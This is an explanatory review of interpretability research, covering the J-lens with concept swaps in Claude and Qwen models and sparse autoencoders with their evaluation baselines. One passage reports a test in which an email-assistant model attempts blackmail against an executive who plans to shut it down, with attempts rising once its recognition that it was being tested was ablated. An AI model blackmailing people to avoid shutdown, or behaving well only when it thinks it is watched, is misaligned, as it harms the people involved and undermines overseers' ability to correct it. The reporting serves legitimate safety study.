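An averaged Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. If a nudge along v has opposite effects in two equally common contexts, the average effect is zero. Ostrow and colleagues write the length of the average response to a unit direction v as a product:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the response in individual cases. ρ_τ and ρ_c lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the response is across later positions and across contexts, respectively. The lens therefore favours directions with large, consistent effects, such as the topic of a document, over directions whose effects change from word to word, such as those for syntax.

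In four open models, the leading directions of J had more consistent effects than random directions did. In small transformers trained on sequences generated by three hidden variables, the J-lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in every run where they differed only in how long they persisted.

The formula doesn't include how much activations vary along v, so the 10% figure is no surprise. The formula also means that a concept's absence from the J-lens is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

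### Swapping one concept for another

The main test of the J-lens is a swap of two concepts. Gurnee and colleagues put the lens vectors for, say, "spider" and "ant" side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amounts of the two vectors that best fit the activation, c = V⁺h. Then they exchange the two amounts:

h → h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ swaps the entries of c. If the amounts are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the edit subtracts 4 times the spider vector and adds 4 times the ant vector. Everything perpendicular to both stays the same.

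For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", making this swap at every token position changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, with the replacement drawn at random from the same category, the swap made the answer that fit the replacement the top prediction 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens vectors succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

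To test whether the J-space matters more than other parts of the activation, the researchers computed a mean difference for each intermediate concept from prompts that implied it in different ways. They split each difference into a J-space part, which typically held 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Then they repeated the swap with each part on 90 questions.

| What was swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
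|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the mean difference | 61% |
| The rest of the mean difference | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

Most of the effect comes from a small part of the vector. The last row suggests that even the rest works mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

The poetry experiment tested whether the model plans ahead. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the J-lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The edit changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, so the planned ending must have influenced the words leading up to it.

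In arithmetic, the intermediate results appeared in the order one would calculate them. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the J-lens list in Opus 4.5 at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers. Patching with mean differences, which doesn't involve the lens, changed the answer at matching depths. Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 showed that later steps operate on these numbers. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7, while replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Because the answer depended on which number was replaced, the edit did more than push the model towards saying "63". Swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space.

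The swap is much less reliable for some kinds of concept. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on 16 simple relations, such as the capital or the language of a country. It succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. Over all 192 trials it succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them along directions that differ from the lens vectors for the number words.

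### What suppression damages and spares

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each position in a band of layers, they removed the activation's component along each of the ten most active lens vectors. They skipped vectors for words among the ten most likely next tokens in an unedited run, so that the edit wouldn't directly suppress the answer.

Even the heaviest edit, which covered the widest range of layers, hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements or finding an answer in a given text. Scores on two-step questions fell to near zero, and scores on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia questions and sonnets dropped well below those of the unedited Haiku 4.5. The researchers interpret this to mean that the J-space carries flexible reasoning but not automatic processing.

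The results also fit a simpler division. The edit spared tasks where the model chooses from a few options or copies from the text, and damaged tasks where it has to come up with its own words. The edit removes directions that dispose the model to say particular words, and the exemption covers only the next token, not words due later in the answer. One result favours the researchers' interpretation. The edit harmed performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, even though writing out the working takes far more words.

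A more targeted experiment avoids this difficulty by using the same fact in several tasks. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all of these tasks. A word can therefore appear in the readout, and be used by the model to answer other questions, without being used in the current task.

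The length of a line of text gave a similar result, except that the readout depended on the task. When the model only had to break lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping the forties for the sixties didn't move the break. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Evidently the model can use a quantity that the J-lens doesn't show.

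### Alternative explanations

The results on two-step questions have an obvious alternative explanation. The lens vector for "France" might resemble the one for "Paris", so that replacing the France vector with the China vector also adds part of the Beijing vector. A subtler possibility is that the model could reach "Paris" in one step by combining a general French direction with a capital-city direction.

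In his review, Nanda argues that the timing of the effects counts against both. Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer over different ranges of layers. If the concept swap worked only through its overlap with the answer swap, both should take effect at the same depth. Instead, the concept swap took effect about 17% earlier, and in those earlier layers it was significantly more effective than the answer swap. Nanda also saw no good alternative explanation for the poetry result, or for an experiment in which "repeat" and "switch" appeared in the lens at the end of a prompt and swapping them reversed the model's choice between A and B.

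He was less convinced by experiments that measure long, sampled responses. In one, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt. When the researchers ablated the lens vectors for such words, the share of responses in which the model remarked that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

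The paper's interpretation is that the model behaves well partly because it recognises the test. Nanda's alternative is that the edit mostly stops the model from writing words like "test". The model may then continue differently, because its own text is part of its input. This problem hardly arises in the two-step questions, where the measured output is a single token. Nanda still expects some real effect, since the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in the responses that didn't mention a test. Banning the same words from the output without editing the activations would be a useful control.

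Nanda also expects the lens's errors to matter more for editing than for reading. A lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses, so ablating it leaves part of the concept behind. Researchers can compensate by steering harder in the opposite direction, but this also amplifies whatever else the vector contains.

### Results on open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 prompts. Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. The lens showed intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and in prompts with typos. Swapping the words that the model was about to report had a weak effect in the expected direction.

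The experiments that best support the idea of intermediate steps replicated less well. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed to replicate, which Nanda thinks may be due to mistakes in the set-up or to a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose vectors are closely related. The timing results counted against this explanation in Claude, but it remains open in Qwen. The clearest evidence that the lens finds intermediate steps comes from Claude models, whose weights outside researchers can't inspect.

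The division of the layers is also less clear in open models. In Claude, Gurnee and colleagues found noisy readouts up to about layer 38, then a long middle band they call the workspace, and from about layer 92, little besides the next token. Nanda found four or five overlapping bands in Qwen. AXR Lab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports Erik Hoel's stronger claim that Anthropic's released code shows no clear three-part structure on open models. The term "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents the comparison for general readers, but the tests of the lens do not depend on it.

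In other studies, the J-space lacked information that a model evidently uses. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the state Llama-3.1-8B uses to decide between pieces of evidence lies outside the J-space. The result held whether the J-space was allowed 5 or 200 lens vectors, and also in comparison with random subspaces of the same size. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space records which concept fills which role, such as who did what to whom. Interventions in the J-space did not change how the models assigned roles, although steering along the same directions changed the output about roles in two of the three models. This is a narrower version of Nanda's worry, since an edit can change a model's output about something without changing how the model works it out.

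### Concepts without a word of their own

The J-lens can show only single tokens. When Sonnet 4.5 read the emails about the affair, "blackmail" appeared as the fragment "black", and in a biology question "photosynthesis" appeared as "phot". What the lens can show therefore depends partly on the tokeniser's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda and his colleagues found these in the lens when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering against these tokens made the model miss puns more often, but ablating them did very little, which fits the expectation that ablation leaves part of a concept behind.

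Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the method to longer words with what they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, averaged the activations at the end of each passage, and computed

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for the word, μ the average over all words, and λ a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Apart from λ, this is the formula for the best linear classifier when groups share a covariance matrix. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which swapping the first fragments of the names could not do. But it sometimes jumped ahead to the answer in early layers, like the tuned lens. That is what one would expect of a method that learns from which activations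 precede a word and never measures the effect of a change.

A list of words also leaves out how the concepts are related. For example, a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model has connected them. At some positions in the middle layers, the top words make no sense to people. Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens.

The researchers also don't know why the first third of the model gives such noisy readouts. The early layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian may translate poorly across so many layers. An experiment that doesn't rely on the lens suggests that the activations themselves change where the readouts become clear. The researchers fed Sonnet 4.5 blends of two country names, mixing their input vectors in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country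 to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one or the other and switched abruptly between them.

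## Sparse autoencoders: rebuilding an activation from a few parts

Probes need labelled examples, and lenses can only show words from the vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids both limits because it learns its dictionary of directions from activations alone. Researchers then work out what the directions mean.

The idea comes from superposition. If every activation is a sum of a few features out of many thousands, then a network trained to rebuild activations from a few parts might learn those features as its parts. This isn't guaranteed, because training rewards only accuracy and sparsity.

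### One activation through the encoder and decoder

Researchers first run a model on a large amount of text and store its activations from one place, such as the residual stream after layer 12. The SAE then processes each activation h in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder produces z, which has one entry per latent, and the function σ sets most entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry by that latent's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results. An SAE has far more latents than the stream has dimensions. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 65,536 latents for a stream of 4,096 dimensions.

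In the original design, σ is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the latents' values, which penalizes using many latents.

Take an activation with two dimensions and three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and adds a bias of −0.2, and the decoder has no bias. For h = (2, 0.3), the dot products are 2, 0.3 and −1.44. Adding the bias gives 1.8, 0.1 and −1.64, and ReLU turns these into z = (1.8, 0.1, 0). The decoder returns

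ĥ = 1.8 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (1.8, 0.1)

The squared error is 0.08. If λ is 0.4, the loss is 0.08 + 0.4 × 1.9 = 0.84.

The reconstruction is too small in both coordinates. Without the bias it would be exact, but the loss would rise to 0.4 × 2.3 = 0.92, so training favours the smaller reconstruction. This effect, called shrinkage, occurs because the penalty depends on how strongly the latents fire as well as how many fire.

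### What the variants change

Later designs mostly separate choosing which latents are active from estimating how strong they are. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty on the size of the entries. With k = 1 and no bias, the example gives (2, 0), which keeps the first part at full strength but loses the small second part.

BatchTopK shares the budget across a batch of activations. If the batch also contains (0.1, 0.2), k = 1 allows two active latents in total. The two largest values, 2 and 0.3, both belong to the first activation, so the second gets no active latents. This lets complicated activations use more latents than simple ones.

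In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold. Values above it pass unchanged and the rest become zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the example again gives (2, 0), but the SAE would reconstruct an activation of (2, 0.7) exactly. The penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their values. This count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training has to approximate one. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty that steers the count towards a chosen target.

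Matryoshka training changes the loss instead of σ. The latents have a fixed order, and the SAE has to rebuild the activation from the first few latents, from longer initial parts of the list, and from the whole list. The first latents therefore have to cover broad patterns. Without this requirement, a wide dictionary may split a general concept into special cases. It may also learn a latent that seems to follow the general concept but has arbitrary exceptions, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls feature absorption.

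Some latents stop firing. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. They add a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error the other latents leave, which can bring them back into use. McDougall and colleagues also had latents that fired too often, and they used an extra penalty to eliminate all those that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

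Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use public ones. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its dictionaries have about 16,000 to a million latents, with targets of 10 to 150 active latents. The earlier Gemma Scope suite covers Gemma 2, and both the Llama Scope suite and Goodfire's SAE cover Llama 3.1 8B. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) still uses GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, as a test case, starting from SAEs released by Joseph Bloom and OpenAI. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team behind that suite has made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

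### How latents get their labels

A trained SAE provides a direction for each latent but no description of what it represents. To find one, researchers look at the texts on which the latent fires most strongly, usually on a page called a feature dashboard. With a million latents this takes too long, so a language model reads some texts on which each latent fires and some on which it doesn't, then writes a description such as "plural subjects".

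To score the description, researchers give it to a language model with new texts in random order and ask the model which texts make the latent fire. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used Llama 3.1 70B for this. For each latent, they took seven texts from each tenth of its range of activity and 50 texts on which it was inactive.

A latent's label can be wrong even when the latent is sound. Suppose a latent fires on all plural subjects, but most strongly in legal documents. Someone who sees only the strongest examples might label it "parties to a lawsuit". That label would fail on most of the weaker examples, although the latent may be what the model uses to choose between "is" and "are". Testing the label on examples from the whole range of activation strengths can expose this mistake. A label that is too broad is harder to catch. If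 a latent fires only on the word "plaintiff" and the inactive texts are a random sample, the label "legal language" will still sort nearly all the test texts correctly, because few of the random ones contain legal language.

Other latents have an obvious effect on the output but no obvious trigger. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* therefore includes intervention scoring, which tests how well a description predicts the change in output when researchers alter the latent. With this method, researchers could explain latents that existing methods had missed. Descriptions of when a latent fires and descriptions of how it affects the output need separate tests.

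A good score doesn't show that the latent is one of the model's own features either, since Korznikov and colleagues got almost the same scores from SAEs with partly random components.

### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

A label describes one latent. To test the whole description of an activation h, researchers replace h with its reconstruction ĥ and run the remaining layers. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) treats the result as a proxy model whose predictions can be compared with the original's.

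The usual measure is the rise in cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Some papers instead report the share of the loss recovered, which compares the SAE with replacing the activation by zeros:

(loss with zeros − loss with ĥ) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

This share can make a poor SAE look good, because replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss so much. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with zeros is 11.0 and the loss with the SAE is 3.4. The SAE has recovered 95% of the loss, yet the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by a third, since e^(−0.4) is 0.67.

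The rise in loss can miss damage too. The loss stays the same if the correct token keeps its probability while the probabilities of other tokens change. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions detects such changes because it compares the probabilities of all tokens.

A high explained variance doesn't ensure a good result on any of these measures. Suppose activations have a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another, and only the second carries grammatical number (singular or plural). An SAE that rebuilds the first perfectly and always gives the mean for the second has an explained variance of 0.99, but its reconstruction gives later layers no information about grammatical number at that position.

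Lawson and colleagues measured both quantities for SAEs with 32 active latents on several models.

| Model | Variance left unexplained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9% | 0.76 |
| Pythia-1b | 10% | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21% | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30% | 0.35 |

The SAE with the worst reconstruction did the least harm. Some of this must come from differences between the models, which may not be equally sensitive to errors. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B. It measures how well the effects of single latents predict their combined effect on three behaviours, including subject-verb agreement. The correlations between unexplained variance and two kinds of prediction error were close to zero, from −0.11 to 0.03. So when an SAE reconstructs better, the combined effects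 of its latents aren't necessarily easier to predict. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that, in artificial data, a wrong dictionary can reconstruct better than the correct one when the SAE is allowed too few active latents.

The rise in loss also depends on where the SAE is placed. McDougall and colleagues found similar explained variance for SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but a consistently larger rise in loss for the residual stream. This makes sense because an error in one MLP's output leaves everything else in the stream intact, while an SAE on the stream replaces the sum of all earlier components' outputs.

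### Are the errors worse than random ones?

The reconstruction error, or error term, is the vector e = h − ĥ. In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random points at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than the random points did. This suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the model's predictions depend on, and Gurnee called the errors pathological.

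The result depends on what "random" means. A random direction in GPT-2 small spreads its length evenly over 768 dimensions. If the model responded mainly to 50 of them, only about 7% of a random step's squared length would lie in those 50. An SAE's error is more likely to lie where activations actually vary, so even a harmless kind of error could look unusually damaging by comparison.

Looking for a fairer baseline, Lee and Heimersheim (*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, 2024) took the difference between two other activations, scaled it to the size of the SAE's error and added it to the original activation. If activations are sums of features, this difference is a mixture of feature directions. An earlier attempt by Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had moved each activation towards a different one. That also subtracts part of the original activation, which has a large effect of its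 own.

With this baseline, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, reconstructions and baseline steps changed the predictions by nearly the same amount, but the match was less close at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. Engels and colleagues summarise the replies as showing that the effect disappears, which slightly overstates the result. The errors no longer look pathological, but an SAE's error still does about as much damage as adding a difference of the same size between activations from two unrelated pieces of text.

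One response is to train the SAE end to end, minimising the KL divergence between the model's predictions with h and those with ĥ. Such SAEs make large errors in the activation that hardly affect the output. Lee and Heimersheim found that lengthening these errors had little effect on the output up to a length of about 50, after which the effect rose steeply. However, the latents' directions affected the output no more than those of ordinary SAEs. An end-to-end SAE can match the output even if the later layers compute it differently, so one version also penalises errors in later activations. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their SAEs on a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence.

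A list of active latents seems to leave something out, even when its statistics are realistic. A real activation in GPT-2 sits in a plateau, a region where small changes barely affect the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE latents that matched some statistical and geometric properties of real ones. They resembled real activations more than cruder versions did, but they had no plateaus.

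### What the errors contain

Engels and colleagues found that a linear regression on the activation can partly predict an SAE's error, so the error is not just unstructured noise. In SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the regression usually accounted for 70–95% of the variation in the size of the error and 15–72% of the variation in the error vector itself. Shrinkage was not the main reason. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but shrinkage alone would make the predicted error point along the activation with a cosine near 1, and the measured cosine was about 0.5.

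Engels and colleagues call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers, linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while nonlinear error stayed about the same if the number of active latents was fixed. Larger SAEs also had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part contains features the dictionary has not learned, and that much of the nonlinear part may be something no dictionary of directions can capture.

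To test this, they trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automatic labelling. Both differences are modest. Both parts of the error contributed to the rise in loss roughly in proportion to their size.

The nonlinear part could also arise simply because the SAE drops small features. In the JumpReLU example with a threshold of 0.5, the SAE drops a second coordinate when it is below 0.5, so the error equals that coordinate. Above 0.5, the SAE keeps the coordinate and the error is zero. No linear function of the activation can match an error that rises up to the threshold and then drops to zero, even though the activation is only a sum of directions. Engels and colleagues tried a better method of choosing latents, which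 reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. However, they kept the number of active latents fixed, so small features still had to drop out. In some layers, the nonlinear part also shrank when the SAE had more active latents, as this explanation would predict.

*At the Edge of Understanding* reports that inputs unlike the training data need more latents and often have a larger reconstruction error. An SAE's average score on ordinary text may therefore overstate how well it describes the unusual cases researchers most want to examine.

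### Errors inside feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses latents to look for circuits, which are small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. Its researchers keep the error in the calculation:

h = ĥ + e

Adding e back restores the model's exact original output, so they can change single latents without the damage a bare reconstruction would cause. They treat the error at each place as one more component, an error node, and estimate its effect alongside those of the latents.

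On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance. But these could include error nodes, which are dense vectors that nobody has interpreted. When the researchers removed all error nodes from the residual stream, performance fell severely, and no circuit of any size could fully restore it. Removing the error nodes of the MLP and attention outputs did less damage. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern using a different method of estimating effects.

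Ablating only a few of the latents in these circuits destroyed the model's performance, even with every error node in place. The model therefore needs both the latents and the error nodes, so the labelled part of the circuit is an incomplete explanation. A circuit diagram with only the latents would not show that anything is missing.

### Dictionaries that span several layers

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so activations at neighbouring layers share much of their content. SAEs trained separately on each layer have to relearn this shared content. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compared labels and found that SAEs on nearby layers are highly similar. But ordinary training does not show which latent at layer 12 corresponds to which latent at layer 13.

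Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on the activations of every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. Each latent then has the same direction at every layer, so one can follow it through the model. They expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers.

Lawson and colleagues found that a latent tended to be active at a single layer for any one token, but that layer differed from text to text. They measured the variance of the layers at which latents were active. Over many texts, a typical latent's variance was 54–88% of the variance for all latents together, so knowing which latent was active gave only limited information about the layer. For a given token, only about 1–10% of the latent's variance remained.

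One explanation is that the model changes how it represents features from layer to layer. Translating the activations with a tuned lens first made latents last slightly longer at a single token but left the overall pattern the same, which suggests that this is more than a simple change of coordinates. The SAE itself may also be responsible. Only 32 latents can be active at once, so a small change in the activation can push one out and bring in a similar one. A feature may therefore still be present after its latent switches off.

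Crosscoders give each latent a separate direction for every layer they cover, so one latent can represent a concept whose direction changes from layer to layer. In the crosscoders that McDougall and colleagues include in Gemma Scope 2, each latent reads from one layer and helps to rebuild that layer and later ones.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove the repeated content before training. They choose a few layers and fit a linear map with a constant, A and c, that predicts each chosen layer's activation from the one before. Then they train the later SAE only on what the prediction misses:

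r = h_later − (A h_earlier + c)

To rebuild the later activation, they apply the map to the earlier reconstruction and add the SAE's reconstruction of r.

In Pythia-1.4B, this lowered the explained variance from 0.82–0.90 to 0.78–0.86. But when the researchers replaced all four chosen layers and gave every SAE the original activations, the new SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary ones at every sparsity level. When each SAE instead received activations already altered by earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs did better with few active latents and the new ones did better with 160 or more. In Gemma 2 9B, with inputs altered in the same way, the new SAEs roughly halved the rise in loss, from 1.6–2.4 to 0.7–1.1, which is still a large rise.

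The comparison favours the new method because its reconstruction of a later layer also uses the latents of every earlier chosen layer, which gives it more active latents than an ordinary SAE with the same k. The method also makes a single layer harder to read. At layer 18 of Pythia, the active latents describe only what the map from layer 12 did not predict. If "plural subject" was present at layer 12 and carried over, it may be missing from the active latents at layer 18 even though the activation still contains it.

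## Tests of sparse features against known answers and random baselines

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even with the wrong dictionary, so researchers need tests of the dictionary itself. The most direct test is to train an SAE on artificial data whose features the researchers chose.

### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues drew their 3,200 feature directions at random in 100 dimensions. Each feature was active independently of the others, at a strength of about 1, and on average 20 were active at once. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, so their size and sparsity matched the data. A feature counts as found here if some latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's.

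When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs found almost none (three of 3,200 for BatchTopK), although their explained variance was about 0.67. In the more realistic version, TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, at the same explained variance. The most common features in that version were active in about one sample in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

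Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is a little odd, because the number of active features varies between samples, mostly from about 15 to 25, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adapt to that variation.

The artificial data are also very crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1 in size, so 20 features active at strength 1 typically produce interference of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45 on an inactive feature. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will therefore measure above 1, the average for an active feature, and an encoder that measured along the true directions would choose many wrong latents. The same calculation for an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active, and 2,304 dimensions, gives only about five inactive features above 1. Real activations may be easier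 in this respect, but real features are also correlated, which makes them harder to separate.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. A TopK SAE with 20 active latents and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 had almost the same explained variance, 0.90 and 0.89. But the average cosine similarity between a true feature and the closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

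### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody can count the features found in a real model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore tested whether the usual scores can distinguish a fully trained SAE from one with random parts. They trained three kinds of baseline:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
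- A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

Besides explained variance and label accuracy, the evaluation used two other scores, sparse probing and an editing test. Sparse probing finds the single latent that best predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and measures its accuracy. Guessing scores 0.5 on both label accuracy and probing. The editing test copies latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Ideally, the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

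These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B.

| SAE | Gemma: variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: variance | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
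| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

On Gemma, the average label score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their headline figures take the best baseline for each score, so the 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline did that well on every score. Across both models and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per SAE, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

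The editing scores on Llama provide very little evidence either way, because all four SAEs score close to 0.5. An edit that changes nothing should also score about 0.5, since it never changes the targeted fact and always preserves the others.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. With the cosine limit at 0.8, a direction can still move far enough from its starting point to have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces that 0.6 to about 0.3. Under the tighter limit, explained variance fell to 0.69, but the probing score fell only to 0.64 and the editing score only to 0.68.

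More importantly, the encoder in both decoder baselines learns freely, and the encoder determines when a latent fires. Label and probing scores depend only on when latents fire, so a high score for these baselines may be justified. The frozen encoder is the better test of labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

The baselines show that an accurate label for when a latent fires is weak evidence that the model itself uses the latent's direction. The editing test doesn't settle whether the model uses any particular direction, because it copies a whole set of latents, and many imperfect directions can together produce the right change. Single-latent probing has a different weakness, which is that some of the 73,728 latents will fit a concept by chance. The frozen encoder's score of 0.64 gives an idea of how close those chance fits can be.

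These results don't show that the fully trained SAEs failed to learn features. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". It helps to run the baselines alongside any new SAE and report the difference, since a probing score of 0.72 is much less impressive if the baseline scores 0.69 than if it scores 0.5.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

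Another control randomizes the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams. One version kept the trained embeddings. To score a latent's label, they marked tokens in a text and asked a language model whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the latent.

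In the largest model, the labels scored about as well on random weights as on trained ones, but the difference was larger in the smallest models. Reconstruction scores were also often similar. As a further control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that a word such as "river" had no consistent input. Label scores then fell to about chance.

A network with random weights still receives the same input vector for every occurrence of "river", and some of that regularity remains after the random layers. An SAE can learn a latent for it, and the label "the word river" is then correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the model learned.

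Heap and colleagues distinguished trained models from random ones with a simple measurement of whether each latent's activity was concentrated on one token or spread over many. The spread increased with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random models. They claim only that an average label score doesn't detect what training adds, not that SAEs miss it.

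### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE finds the model's own features, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the second SAE often learns different features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, had only 30% of their latents in common. TopK SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same sparsity.

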